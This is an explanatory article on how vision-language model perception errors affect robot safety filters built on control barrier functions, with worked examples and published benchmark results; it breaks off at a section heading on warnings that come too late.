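# Which vision-language perception errors make robots unsafe, and which only make them over-cautious

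## How a scene description becomes a limit on robot motion

A safety filter is software that checks each command sent to a robot's motors and changes it only if it would break a constraint, such as staying clear of a wall or keeping a joint within a set angle. Engineers have traditionally written these constraints by hand, in coordinates the robot can measure. This works well in a factory cell where nothing moves unexpectedly, but much less well in a kitchen or hospital corridor, where many hazards have no fixed position and often no solid shape. A wet floor sign, for example, marks a hazard that covers the floor around it.

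Several research groups have therefore used a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, to identify the hazards in a scene. The filter then keeps the robot away from whatever the model identifies, so the VLM's mistakes carry over into the constraint. Some of these mistakes let the robot do harm, while others only make it stop, slow down, or detour around something harmless.

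In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a robot arm with a filter that uses a language model's judgement of what is unsafe. For example, an arm carrying a cup of water should not pass over a laptop, because the water may spill. Suppose the cup has to travel from one end of a table to the other, with an open laptop in between. The source of the motion commands, called the nominal controller, may be a learned policy, a planner or a person at a joystick. In this example, it does not account for spills.

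### From the picture to the keep-out region

The VLM receives a camera image and written instructions, and its answer names the objects that matter for safety. In the cup example, a correct answer has to include the word "laptop". The instructions vary widely in how specific they are. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a robot arm, asks for exactly one obstacle, the most critical, by colour and type. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), whose robots drive or walk through buildings and streets, describes general categories such as "hazard indicators" and leaves the model to find instances.

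The model then attaches a spatial rule. If the arm is holding water, the rule for a laptop is "above", because spilled water falls. With a dry sponge instead, the laptop would need no such rule, because the hazard depends on both objects. Ravichandran and colleagues give their model four rules to choose from: ON for surfaces, NEAR for solid objects, AROUND for things whose surroundings are dangerous, and BETWEEN for gaps such as those closed off by a row of traffic cones.

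The next step, grounding, turns the word "laptop" into a location and shape in the robot's map. A separate vision model marks the part of the image that matches the word, and a depth camera measures the distance at each of those pixels. A pixel *a* columns to the side of the image centre, at depth *d*, corresponds to a point *a·d/F* to the side of the camera's axis, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. *F* is 552 for the camera that Ravichandran and colleagues used in their hardware tests. With that camera and a laptop one metre away, an outline that extends ten pixels past the laptop's edge places that edge about 1.8 cm too far out, and a depth reading 5% too long places the whole laptop 5 cm too far away.

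The software now draws a keep-out region, the space the robot may not enter. Hu and colleagues wrap the object's points in the smallest ellipsoid that holds them. For "above", the region has to be a column that rises from the laptop to beyond the arm's reach. Ravichandran and colleagues divide the ground plane into 20 cm squares and forbid any square where more depth points came from areas the model had marked unsafe than from areas it had marked safe.

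### How the filter enforces it

The filter needs the region in the form of a function. Let *x* be the robot's state, which for this example can simply be the position of the cup. A control barrier function (CBF), written h(x), is at least zero where the state is safe and negative inside the keep-out region. The simplest choice is the distance from the cup to the edge of the region, with a minus sign inside. The state changes according to

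ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where *u* is the command, f(x) is the drift (how the state would change with no command at all) and g(x) describes how a command acts on the state. The filter lets a command through only if

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient ∇h(x) is the direction in which h grows fastest, so here it points straight away from the forbidden column. The left side is therefore the rate at which the cup's distance from the column changes. On the right, α(h) is zero when h = 0 and rises with h. The distance may therefore shrink quickly when the cup is far from the column, only slowly when it is close, and not at all at the edge, where h = 0.

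Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed this condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* to replace a stricter one under which h could never decrease. Under the stricter condition, the arm could not move any closer to the laptop, even from the far end of the table. To prove that the looser condition is still enough, they consider only the edge of the safe set, where α is zero and h therefore cannot decrease. By an older theorem of Nagumo's, a state that starts in the safe set then never leaves it.

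Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter takes the one closest to the nominal command u_nom:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to the condition above.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), gives a one-line solution to this problem for a robot with no limits on its commands. If the nominal command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough motion to meet the condition.

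As an invented example, suppose the command is the cup's velocity, so there is no drift, and α(h) = 2h, with h in metres and speeds in metres per second. The cup is 10 cm from the column, and the operator pushes it straight at the laptop at 0.5 m/s. The condition allows an approach speed of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, so the filter adds 0.3 m/s in the opposite direction. The filter leaves any sideways motion unchanged. If the operator keeps pushing, the permitted speed falls with the distance, and after one second the cup is still about 1.4 cm from the column. In this set-up, zero velocity satisfies the condition whenever the cup is outside the region, so the filter can always stop the arm.

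The slope of α sets how abruptly the limit on approach speed tightens as distance shrinks, and designers choose very different slopes. Hu and colleagues use α(h) = 10h for an arm at a table, which permits an approach of 1 m/s at a distance of 10 cm. Ravichandran and colleagues use 0.25h, which permits 2.5 cm/s at the same distance.

The proof guarantees that the cup stays where h is at least zero, but h describes the region that the software drew, not the laptop itself. Hu and colleagues state this dependence in their theorem, which guarantees that the arm's gripper will not hit the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate and the fitted shape encloses the whole object.

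### Five ways the constraint can be wrong

Suppose first that the model lists a lamp and a stack of books but leaves out the laptop. This is a missed hazard, or false negative, meaning a real hazard for which no constraint exists. The filter has no laptop constraint to check the command against, so the cup crosses the keyboard at whatever speed the operator commands, and no warning appears.

In a false alarm, or false positive, the software builds a constraint for a hazard that is absent or harmless. The model might take a black folder for a laptop, or flag the real laptop while the arm is carrying the dry sponge. Either way, the arm stops at the edge of a column of space it could safely enter, or detours around it.

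A misplaced boundary is a keep-out region drawn for a real hazard but in the wrong place or at the wrong size. The effect depends on the direction of the error. If a depth error places the column 5 cm too far from the robot, a strip of the laptop's keyboard is left exposed. If the column is 5 cm too close, the arm loses a strip of free table on the near side, and the far side of the laptop may also be exposed because the whole column has moved. Clean-up steps can also leave part of a hazard exposed. Hu and colleagues discard the 20% of depth points furthest from the object's centre to remove stray readings, and if some of those points belonged to the corner of the laptop, the region comes out too small.

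A wrong spatial relation is a subtler error, because the model still identifies the laptop correctly. For example, it may choose "around" instead of "above". The resulting region may block the table beside the laptop, where a cup does no harm, yet leave open the air half a metre above the keyboard if the software doesn't draw the region tall enough.

Lastly, a late constraint is correct but arrives or changes after the robot needed it. If somebody puts the laptop down while the arm is moving, the chain has to run again from the image. In the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, the VLM took 4.37 seconds on average to answer, grounding took another 0.75, and the filter took 0.04. An arm moving at a modest 20 cm per second would carry the cup about a metre in that time, far enough to pass the laptop on most tables.

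A filter is over-conservative when it blocks or slows motion that was in fact safe. False alarms are one of several causes. Another is an α with a very gentle slope, which slows the arm even near a perfectly placed boundary. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that evaluate actions using a learned summary of the camera image. It separately measures the share of hazardous actions a filter accepts and the share of safe actions it rejects. Measuring both is useful because a developer can keep accepted hazards below a chosen level by adjusting a threshold on held-out examples, even with a poor classifier, but the filter will then typically reject more safe actions.

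### Counting the errors

Researchers look for these errors in offline and closed-loop tests. An offline test scores answers on recorded data, while in a closed-loop test the system's output moves the robot and so changes what the camera records next. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) ran an offline test by placing imaginary stationary robots on the ground in public video of pedestrians and working out frame by frame whether each robot would have stopped. They state explicitly that such results are not evidence of avoided collisions.

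The two kinds of test can disagree because the robot's motion changes what its camera sees next. In the cup example, once the filter has pushed the arm aside, the camera may view the laptop from a new angle, and the model may detect a laptop it missed in the previous frame. Motion can also make errors more likely. The appendix to *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot whose every wrong action shifts the scene further from the recorded one and raises the chance of another mistake, an effect that replaying a fixed record leaves out. Tests of self-driving cars have the same gap. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an offline score measures how a system does in situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop score measures how it does in situations it got itself into.

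In either setting, the usual summary starts with a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented numbers for a model that judges 1,000 moments of arm motion, 50 of them hazardous. The prevalence, meaning the share of moments that are hazardous, is therefore 5%.

| | Model flags a hazard | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 40 | 10 (missed hazards) |
| No hazard | 95 (false alarms) | 855 |

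Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is 89.5% (895 of 1,000). Recall, the share of real hazards that the model flags, is 80% (40 of 50). Precision, the share of flags that are real hazards, is about 30% (40 of 135). Precision is low even though the model wrongly flags only a tenth of safe moments, because safe moments outnumber hazardous ones nineteen to one.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A model that never flagged anything would score 95%, better than the one in the table, but the robot would carry the cup over the laptop every time. Taiwo and Ekechi therefore report two error rates, the share of unsafe moments in which the robot proceeds (10 of 50 in the table) and the share of safe moments in which it stops (95 of 950). Whether it is better to lower one rate by raising the other depends on how many false alarms someone judges to be as bad as one missed hazard.

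Even recall and precision leave out some errors that can affect the robot's motion and count others that don't. If the scorer checks only the object's name, a laptop counts as a success in the table even when the model flags it with the wrong rule ("under"), flags it four seconds too late or grounds it 10 cm from where it stands. If the model misses a second laptop on a shelf that the arm never goes near, recall drops but the motion stays the same. A false alarm on that shelf doesn't change the motion either. A score on images therefore doesn't show which errors affect the motion, or whether they move the robot towards the hazard or keep it out of safe space.

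## What the control mathematics says each error does

The filter's proof covers only the keep-out region that the software drew. Harm can occur where that region misses dangerous space, and the robot is over-cautious where the region covers safe space by mistake. The five errors differ in which of these problems they cause. A false alarm can also place a keep-out region on top of the robot, which breaks the proof's condition that the robot starts in safe space.

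### Missed hazards

If the VLM leaves out a hazard, the guarantee still holds but doesn't cover that hazard. The robot stays where h is at least zero, and h is positive over a wet floor that the map doesn't mark. As *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out, classical CBF filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. In one trial by Ravichandran and colleagues, the VLM listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet floor sign that was visible in the image, so the floor around the sign stayed open to the robot.

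Harm is possible only if the nominal controller steers the robot across the wet patch. Even then, other constraints sometimes happen to help. For example, ordinary obstacle avoidance would keep the robot off the plastic sign, though not off the water beside it.

Earlier filters that reason over uncertain objects assume a known, fixed number of them. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and allows for doubt about which objects exist. Its underwater robot keeps a cloud of weighted particles, whose total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. The filter keeps the expected number inside the robot's danger zone below ln(1/(1−τ)), which is about 0.05 for a risk level τ of 5%. This helps with an object that the sonar detects only intermittently, but new particles depend on the measurements,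 so an object that never produces a measurement adds almost no weight.

### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards a hazard whose near edge is 2.0 m from the start, and the filter adds a margin of 0.2 m. With a perfect estimate, the robot stops at 1.8 m. If the software places the edge at 2.3 m, the robot stops at 2.1 m, which is 0.1 m past the true edge. If the software places it at 1.7 m, the robot stops at 1.5 m and can't reach a goal at 1.7 m, although the goal is 0.3 m short of the true edge.

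In general, let the true edge be at p, the estimated edge at p + e, and the margin be m. The filter holds the robot at or before

x = p + e − m.

This point lies past the true edge exactly when e > m. An error that places the hazard too far away is therefore harmless unless it exceeds the margin, in which case the robot can intrude by e − m. When e is negative, the robot never reaches the hazard, but it also can't reach any goal within m − e of the edge (0.5 m in the example).

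The filter also limits the speed at which the robot crosses the true edge. At the edge, h equals e − m, which is 0.1 m in this example, so with α(h) = 2h the robot crosses at no more than 0.2 m/s. A slightly misplaced boundary around a solid object may therefore lead to a slow bump, whereas missing the object would lead to a full-speed collision. At the top of a staircase, even a slow crossing can cause a fall.

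Only the spare part of a robot's margin can absorb error. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) add five parts to get their margin: the robot's footprint, its localisation error, perception error, delay and a reserve. The robot's own body takes up the footprint part, so that part cannot absorb error. They base the perception part on both the VLM's confidence and the error in projecting the image onto the floor, because a confident detection can still be mapped to the wrong place.

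If a depth camera over-reads by a fixed percentage and the software keeps re-measuring, the error shrinks as the robot approaches the edge, and the robot never crosses it. A camera that reads (1 + k) times the true distance shows 0.2 m when the true distance is 0.2/(1 + k) m, which is still more than zero. But Ravichandran and colleagues discard readings closer than 3 m, since nearby objects block the view and make VLM mistakes more likely, and readings beyond 7 m, where depth measurements get worse. A 5% over-reading between those limits would misplace the edge by 15 to 35 cm, and driving closer wouldn't correct it.

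The same arithmetic applies when the map is right but the robot is wrong about its own position. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. After 2 m, an obstacle ahead could seem 36 cm further away than it was. They also added a 15 cm sideways bias. With a standard CBF, the robot's centre crossed a keep-out boundary in three of ten runs. When the robot started on the left of the course, the sideways bias caused the failure. When it started on the right, that bias would have steered it clear, but the underestimated distance carried it into the second obstacle. The same position error can therefore be harmful on one approach and harmless on another.

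### The wrong spatial rule

The effect of a wrong relation depends on how the chosen region overlaps the correct one. In the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, NEAR marks only the object's own pixels, AROUND widens the object's outline, and BETWEEN marks everything that a tight band around all the objects would enclose. Choosing NEAR instead of AROUND for a wet floor sign leaves the wet floor open to the robot, while choosing AROUND instead of NEAR for a desk only keeps the robot off some floor it could have used.

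Neither the AROUND region nor the BETWEEN region contains the other, so confusing them can make a robot both unsafe and over-cautious. For example, a row of traffic cones, 1.5 m apart, might close off a work area. BETWEEN forbids the whole row. If the VLM chooses AROUND, the software draws a separate patch at each cone and widens it by 50 pixels. This adds roughly 25 pixels per side, or about 14 cm for a cone 3 m from the hardware camera. Most of each gap stays open, so a small robot can drive into the work area. The patches also block strips of floor in front of the cones where the robot could safely have passed.

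### Constraints that arrive late

The distance a robot covers while waiting for its VLM is its speed multiplied by the delay. In Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison of models, Gemma 3 27B, the VLM they chose for their robots, took 4.1 s on average to answer. At 0.5 m/s, a robot covers 2.05 m in that time. If a hazard first comes into view closer than this, the robot reaches it before the constraint is in place.

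That figure assumes that the camera takes its picture at the moment the hazard appears. If the VLM handles one image at a time and the hazard appears just after a picture, the robot has to wait 8.2 s for two answers and travels 4.1 m in that time. If a hazard first becomes visible at distance d, the robot is safe only at speeds up to (d − m)/T, where m is the margin and T is the delay. For a hazard first visible at 3 m and a margin of 0.2 m, the limit is 0.68 m/s if the robot waits for one answer and 0.34 m/s if it waits for two.

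Delayed map updates can make a robot unsafe around new or moving hazards. They don't cause this problem for a fixed hazard already in the map, because the filter compares the robot's current position with the map in every control cycle. Delay can also make the robot over-cautious. When a person walks away, their keep-out region blocks empty floor until the next update.

Dwedar and colleagues handle delay in two ways, both of which make the robots more likely to stop. They widen each obstacle by the distance the robot can travel during one processing cycle. With a 4.1 s cycle and a speed of 0.5 m/s, that alone would add about two metres on every side, enough to block an ordinary corridor. Their robots also discard any command older than a set limit. That limit has to be longer than the normal processing time, or the robots would discard every command, so the rule catches only unusually long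 delays.

### When a false alarm blocks and when it pushes

A robot controlled by velocity commands can always stop before it reaches a falsely detected obstacle ahead, so the error causes a detour or a halt.

Enough forbidden regions can block every route. Researchers who work on robots in crowds call this the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition: "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe, and the robot freezes". *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that halts or oscillates indefinitely because its collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. This research is about predicting pedestrians, not about VLMs, but a VLM's false alarms also add to the forbidden space.

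Better prediction doesn't fully prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports that a robot with perfect knowledge of each person's path can still freeze if its planner ignores that people make room. It also warns that taking an arbitrary path through the crowd, a quick way to escape a freeze, is often dangerous. Over-caution can also reduce performance well before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one study with a threefold loss of performance at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze only at 0.55.

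A false alarm becomes more serious when an update marks the robot's current position as unsafe. Suppose a phantom region appears and the robot stands 0.3 m inside its edge. Then h is −0.3, and with α(h) = 2h the condition requires h to rise at 0.6 m/s or more. Standing still breaks the constraint, so the filter drives the robot towards the nearest edge of the phantom region, even if the operator has let go of the joystick. With the 10h that Hu and colleagues use, the required rate would be 3 m/s, and with the 0.25h of Ravichandran and colleagues it would be 7.5 cm/s. If the VLM has also missed a hazard on that side, the filter drives the robot towards it.

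Ravichandran and colleagues argue that their system always has a permitted command because the robot can stop. This holds only under their separate assumption that no update ever puts the robot inside an unsafe region. Han and colleagues treat the jump at each sensor update explicitly. Their proof covers the smooth motion between updates, and they derive an additional condition that each update must meet.

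Two constraints can also conflict. Suppose the phantom from before is still present and a real person stands behind the robot, with the edge of the person's keep-out region 0.1 m away. The person's constraint lets the robot back up at no more than 0.2 m/s, but the phantom's constraint requires at least 0.6 m/s in the same direction, so no command satisfies both. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy for a filter with no permitted command, a slack variable. The filter may break the constraint by an amount δ, and a large penalty on δ² keeps the breach small. The software can't identify which region is the phantom, and if the designer gives both constraints the same penalty, the robot backs towards the person at 0.4 m/s, twice the speed that the person's own constraint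 permits.

Robots with momentum meet these conflicts more often. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.56 m to stop, so no command can stop it in time if a phantom appears 0.4 m ahead. Kim and Kim (2026) counted such events in *KEPT*, using a simulated quadrotor in a foggy tunnel, where the keep-out region grows as walls become visible late. In two sets of flights, the filter found no permitted command in 5.4% and 4.6% of its control periods. It then braked as hard as it could instead of relaxing a constraint, and the most critical safety margin never went negative in those periods. Updates also put the drone's planned position inside the safety margin 151 times in one set and 211 times in the other. Pushing the planned position away from the walls corrected most of these, and resetting it corrected the rest.

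Hard braking is a sensible fallback for a drone in an empty tunnel, but it may cause harm when a robot has a person close behind it or is carrying a pan of hot soup.

### Filters that allow for a wrong position

The example with the 0.2 m margin left open how large the margin should be. Dean and colleagues answer this for errors with a known bound. Let x̂ be the estimated state, and suppose that it differs from the true state by at most ε. A measurement-robust CBF is an h for which some command always satisfies a stricter condition:

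∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

L₁ and L₂ are the greatest rates at which the terms of the ordinary condition can change with the state, L₂ for the term that contains the command and L₁ for the others. Moving from the estimate to the true state can therefore shift the ordinary condition by at most the amount subtracted here. So if the strict condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at the true state, and the earlier proof applies.

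In the straight-line example there is no drift, and the direction away from the hazard is the same everywhere, so L₂ = 0. With α(h) = 2h, L₁ = 2, and the permitted approach speed becomes 2(h(x̂) − ε). The filter behaves as if the edge were ε closer. With ε = 0.3 m and no other margin, the robot stops at 2.0 m if it estimates the edge at 2.3 m, and at 1.4 m if it estimates the edge at 1.7 m. The bound keeps the robot from crossing the true edge at 2.0 m, but the robot can now stop up to 0.6 m short of it.

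*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a real Segway driving at 1 m/s toward a limit at 2 m, with a camera-based position estimate and an error bound of 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed within the limit. According to the paper, the robust filter becomes more conservative as the error bound grows.

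The condition can also become impossible to satisfy. Near a round post of radius R, the direction away from the post changes quickly as the robot moves around it, and L₂ is 1/R. If ε reaches R, the subtracted term cancels any benefit from steering away. A robot whose estimated distance from the post is less than ε then has no command that satisfies the condition, because it can't tell which side of the post it is on.

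Rober and colleagues compared later filters for this problem, testing each on 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights past a single obstacle. At an error level of 0.3, 17.7% of flights became unsafe with the standard CBF. Three filters that tighten the constraint at the estimated state still failed in 3.8% to 15.7% of flights. A filter that searches for one command that is safe for every possible true state had no failures, but 2% of its flights ran out of time because it did not converge on a way round the obstacle. Rober and colleagues' own learned filter had no failures or timeouts and took 0.06 s longer than the standard CBF on a flight of about 4.5 s, but it has no formal guarantee.

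None of these filters covers a missed object, because they all take h as given. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement uniquely determines the robot's state, and they bound the error in that state, but a missed hazard is an error in h. Suppose an undetected sign is 0.5 m away and the nearest mapped obstacle is 6 m away, so h is 6 when it should be 0.5. A bound of 5.5 m would cover the difference, but it would also keep the robot more than five metres from everything in the map. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes a narrower gap. These filters cover fixed, bounded errors, and a perception model may exceed its bound on images unlike its training data.

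### Putting a probability on the missed hazard

Ravichandran and colleagues model missed hazards directly. Their theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first, safe initialisation, is that no map update declares the robot's current position unsafe, which requires perception to find each hazard before the robot enters it. The second is that the detection probability is known, as a function that gives a conservative estimate of the chance of detecting a hazard at a given distance in one new look.

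Let r be the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not yet detected, and let its score be c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants. The score is small when the hazard is far away and rises to c/ℓ on contact. Moving forward raises the expected score, and each new look that finds nothing lowers it, because a nearby hazard would probably have shown up. If the robot takes enough looks to keep the expected score below δ − γ times its contact value, the probability that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ. The γ term allows for scenes in which the VLM's detection rate is worse than the assumed function. The proof uses Ville's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a one-in-n chance of ever reaching n times its starting value.

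The certificate uses c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, so the score is 10 at contact and 0.24 at 4 m. Its target is δ = 0.1, or safe passage on 90% of trajectories. It assumes a detection probability of 75%, a cautious version of the 85% that the VLM scored on the paper's images, and three looks during a 4 m approach at 0.35 m/s. If the looks are independent, all three miss with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, which seems well below the allowed failure rate of 10%.

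How much of that room remains depends on the assumptions. Independence is the weakest, since a sign that the VLM misses in one picture looks much the same in the next. The paper's main text reserves a third of the risk for γ, but the appendix calculation sets γ to zero, which the paper describes as not conservative. It adds that if the VLM failed completely in a quarter of contexts, the certificate would fall to 75%.

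The certificate also overestimates how many looks the robot gets. It assumes about 3 s per answer, but the measured time for the VLM and grounding together was about 5.1 s. Only two full cycles fit into the 4 m approach, and the chance of missing the hazard in both is 6.3%. The system also ignores depth readings closer than 3 m. If a hazard first appears around a corner at 4 m, the robot gets only one useful look, because it is about 2.5 m from the hazard before the VLM can take the next picture. The chance of a miss is then 25%.

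The theorem treats one detection as enough, but the map marks a square as forbidden only when unsafe depth points outnumber safe ones. If three looks contributed equally, at least two would have to be right, and the failure probability would be 15.6%. Later looks come from closer up and probably contribute more points, so the true figure should be lower. The theorem is sound given its assumptions, but the 90% is best read as a design calculation, and even if it held exactly, one trajectory in ten would enter a hazard.

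### Does a safer margin cost progress?

Kim and Kim choose the margin from data using conformal prediction. They record how much further away each wall appeared than it really was, and set the margin to a value that at least 90% of these errors do not exceed. As in the 2.0 m example, staying out of the keep-out region guarantees the required clearance wherever the error is no larger than the margin. They calibrate separately for four levels of sensor degradation, because a single margin is too small in thick fog and too large in clear air.

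On recordings of a ground robot in smoke, the keep-out region contained 91.8% of the unsafe cells, against 56.5% for a fixed 0.3 m buffer. It also took up 77% of the scored space, against 26% for the buffer, which is the usual tradeoff between safety and progress. The 90% target applies to one map cell at one moment, not to a whole flight. It may not hold along the route a planner picks, because planners favor cells that look clear, including those that look clear by mistake.

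Their flight simulation instead compares two planners given identical keep-out regions. The usual planner treats the region as an obstacle, adds its own clearance and emergency stop, and doesn't reserve braking distance in case the region grows. The new one drops the extra clearance and checks braking distance both when it plans and at every command. Over 189 paired cases, the new planner entered the region in 8 flights and reached 132 goals, while the usual planner entered it in 27 and reached 126.

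Entries fell substantially. The gain in goals was small, and its confidence intervals include zero in both sets of flights, so the safer reading is that fewer entries came with no loss of progress overall. An entry is not the same as a collision, since the truly unsafe space began at least 0.465 m inside the boundary. The new planner's entries were at most 0.10 m deep, while one flight with the usual planner hit a wall. Adding only the command filter to the usual planner reduced entries to 10 flights, with 128 goals, so most of the benefit came without the new planner.

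The result also varied by condition. In clear air with the wider of two clearances, the new planner reached fewer goals than the usual one in both sets of flights (15 against 20 and 13 against 21). Across all clear-air cases, fifteen of its flights never left the start because the planner rejected every plan for passing too close to the keep-out region.

This suggests that some over-caution in a robot with VLM-built constraints comes from stacked buffers and crude braking rules, which engineers can fix without improving the VLM. The evidence comes from one drone in one simulated tunnel, with walls taken from a range map rather than hazards named by a VLM. The counts of 8 and 27 include only entries into mapped regions, so the comparison doesn't cover hazards missing from the map.

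## Which way the models err on images and clips

The same VLM can miss most hazards in one test and flag most safe scenes as hazardous in another, and accuracy scores don't show the difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from offline tests on recorded, simulated or generated images.

### Contact between a robot arm and an object

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested whether VLMs can tell when a simulated robot arm has broken a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". Eleven models each received two views, one of the whole scene and one from the arm's wrist. A frame counted as a violation if the arm, or something it held or pushed, touched the named object, or if that object had toppled. The test set had 250 frames with a violation and 250 without.

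| Model | Violations missed (of 250) | Safe frames flagged (of 250) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 109 | 12 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 118 | 22 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 112 | 56 | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 167 | 13 | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 36 | 161 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 175 | 63 | 52.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 250 | 0 | 50.0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's robotics model, had the highest accuracy but caught only 56.4% of violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but was less accurate than four models that missed at least three times as many. Which of the two would make the better monitor depends on how many false alarms someone considers as bad as one miss. A later section works out the break-even point.

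Five of the eleven models labeled almost every frame safe. Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B missed all 250 violations, and three others caught fewer than 10%. All five still scored about 50%, because half of the frames were safe.

Some of the errors come from basic perception. When Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven models which object the gripper was holding, Gemini was right 74.2% of the time, and nine of the other ten were right less than half the time.

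Longer views didn't help either. On 276 windows of ten frames each, Gemini again did best, but it caught only 37.6% of the windows that contained a violation. It scored 54.7% overall, while a model that always answered "violation" would have scored 68.5%, because that share of the windows contained one. In household video, *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that models missed brief hazards at low frame rates and that very high rates added noise. Five frames per second worked best.

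These misses differ from missed hazards in a safety filter because the models were judging whether the arm had already broken a rule that a person supplied. A VLM that builds constraints has to name the bottle before the arm reaches it, which may be easier.

### Collisions between a mobile robot, people and furniture

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, present TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated indoor episodes in which a four-legged robot shares rooms with a person. They drew 450 clips of three images each for two tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching the scene (a wall or furniture, for example) or touching the person. In the other, it had to decide whether either kind of collision was about to happen, usually within a second. The simulator supplied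 the correct answers.

The main score was Macro-F1, which averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over the three classes. The best model scores were 56.2% for present contact, from GPT-5.5 with four camera views, and 51.2% for early warning, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human expert who saw the same kind of clips from all four views scored 74.1% and 75.3%, respectively.

Average accuracy by type of clip shows which way the models erred:

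| Type of clip | Contact now? | Collision coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, ordinary motion | 76% | 39% |
| Safe, but close to a person | 79% | 44% |
| Collision with a person | 39% | 57% |
| Collision with the scene | 21% | 34% |

When asked about the present, the models recognised more than three-quarters of the safe clips but only a fifth of the collisions with the scene. When asked about the next moment, they caught more collisions but flagged over half of the safe clips. These safe clips are built the same way in both tasks, so the change in the question probably accounts for most of the shift.

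Wang and colleagues read the models' explanations and found several patterns that led to misses. When a wall filled the gripper camera's view, a model would dismiss it on the grounds that the robot's body was further back. Models also required evidence that a camera rarely provides, such as an object visibly deforming. Others treated the three images as unrelated and overlooked a shrinking distance.

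The false alarms came mostly from models treating closeness to a person as a collision. A person can look very close in a gripper camera's view while standing still or well outside the robot's path. Some models also inferred a collision when the person wasn't visible.

In a third kind of error, the model warned about the person instead of the wall or furniture. This accounted for about half (50.8%) of the errors on upcoming collisions with the scene. In a robot with VLM-built constraints, a similar mix-up could produce both a missed hazard and a false alarm, because the filter would keep the robot away from the person but not from the wall.

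In near-miss clips, the robot came within 1.5 m of the person without touching them. With cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm on 77% of these clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64%, the expert on 47% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 34%. With two outside views added, the expert's rate fell to 22%, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at 70% or more. Slowing down so close to a person may be sensible, so not all of these alarms would be over-cautious.

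Fewer false alarms didn't always mean better judgement. Replacing the camera images with a map of both paths cut Robotics-ER's false alarms on near misses to 6%, but it also cut the model's F1 for upcoming collisions with the scene from 36.8% to 8.5%. With the map, GPT-5.5's false alarms fell from 77% to 34%, and its F1 for those collisions barely changed.

The models miss contact with walls and furniture partly because of the camera views. With only the arm and head views, the expert's F1 for present contact with the scene was 34.2%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 34.7%. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and light contact leaves no visible trace.

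To check that the errors weren't caused by simulation, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people. The recordings contain no collisions, so the model had to say whether the robot was within 1 m of the person wearing the camera. It missed 8 of 25 close encounters and raised false alarms on 16 of 25 safe clips. In 49 of the 50 clips its answer followed from its own distance estimates, but those estimates correlated at only 0.24 with the measured distances. The model estimated less than 1 m in 6 of the 20 images where the true distance was over 2 m.

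Distance estimates were on average only 0.13 m too short, but individual errors varied widely in both directions. A robot that used such estimates to place its keep-out regions would put some too close to itself and others too far away. This is a good reason to take distances from a depth camera, as the systems described earlier do, and use the VLM only to name the hazard and its spatial rule.

### Warnings that come too late, too early or not at all

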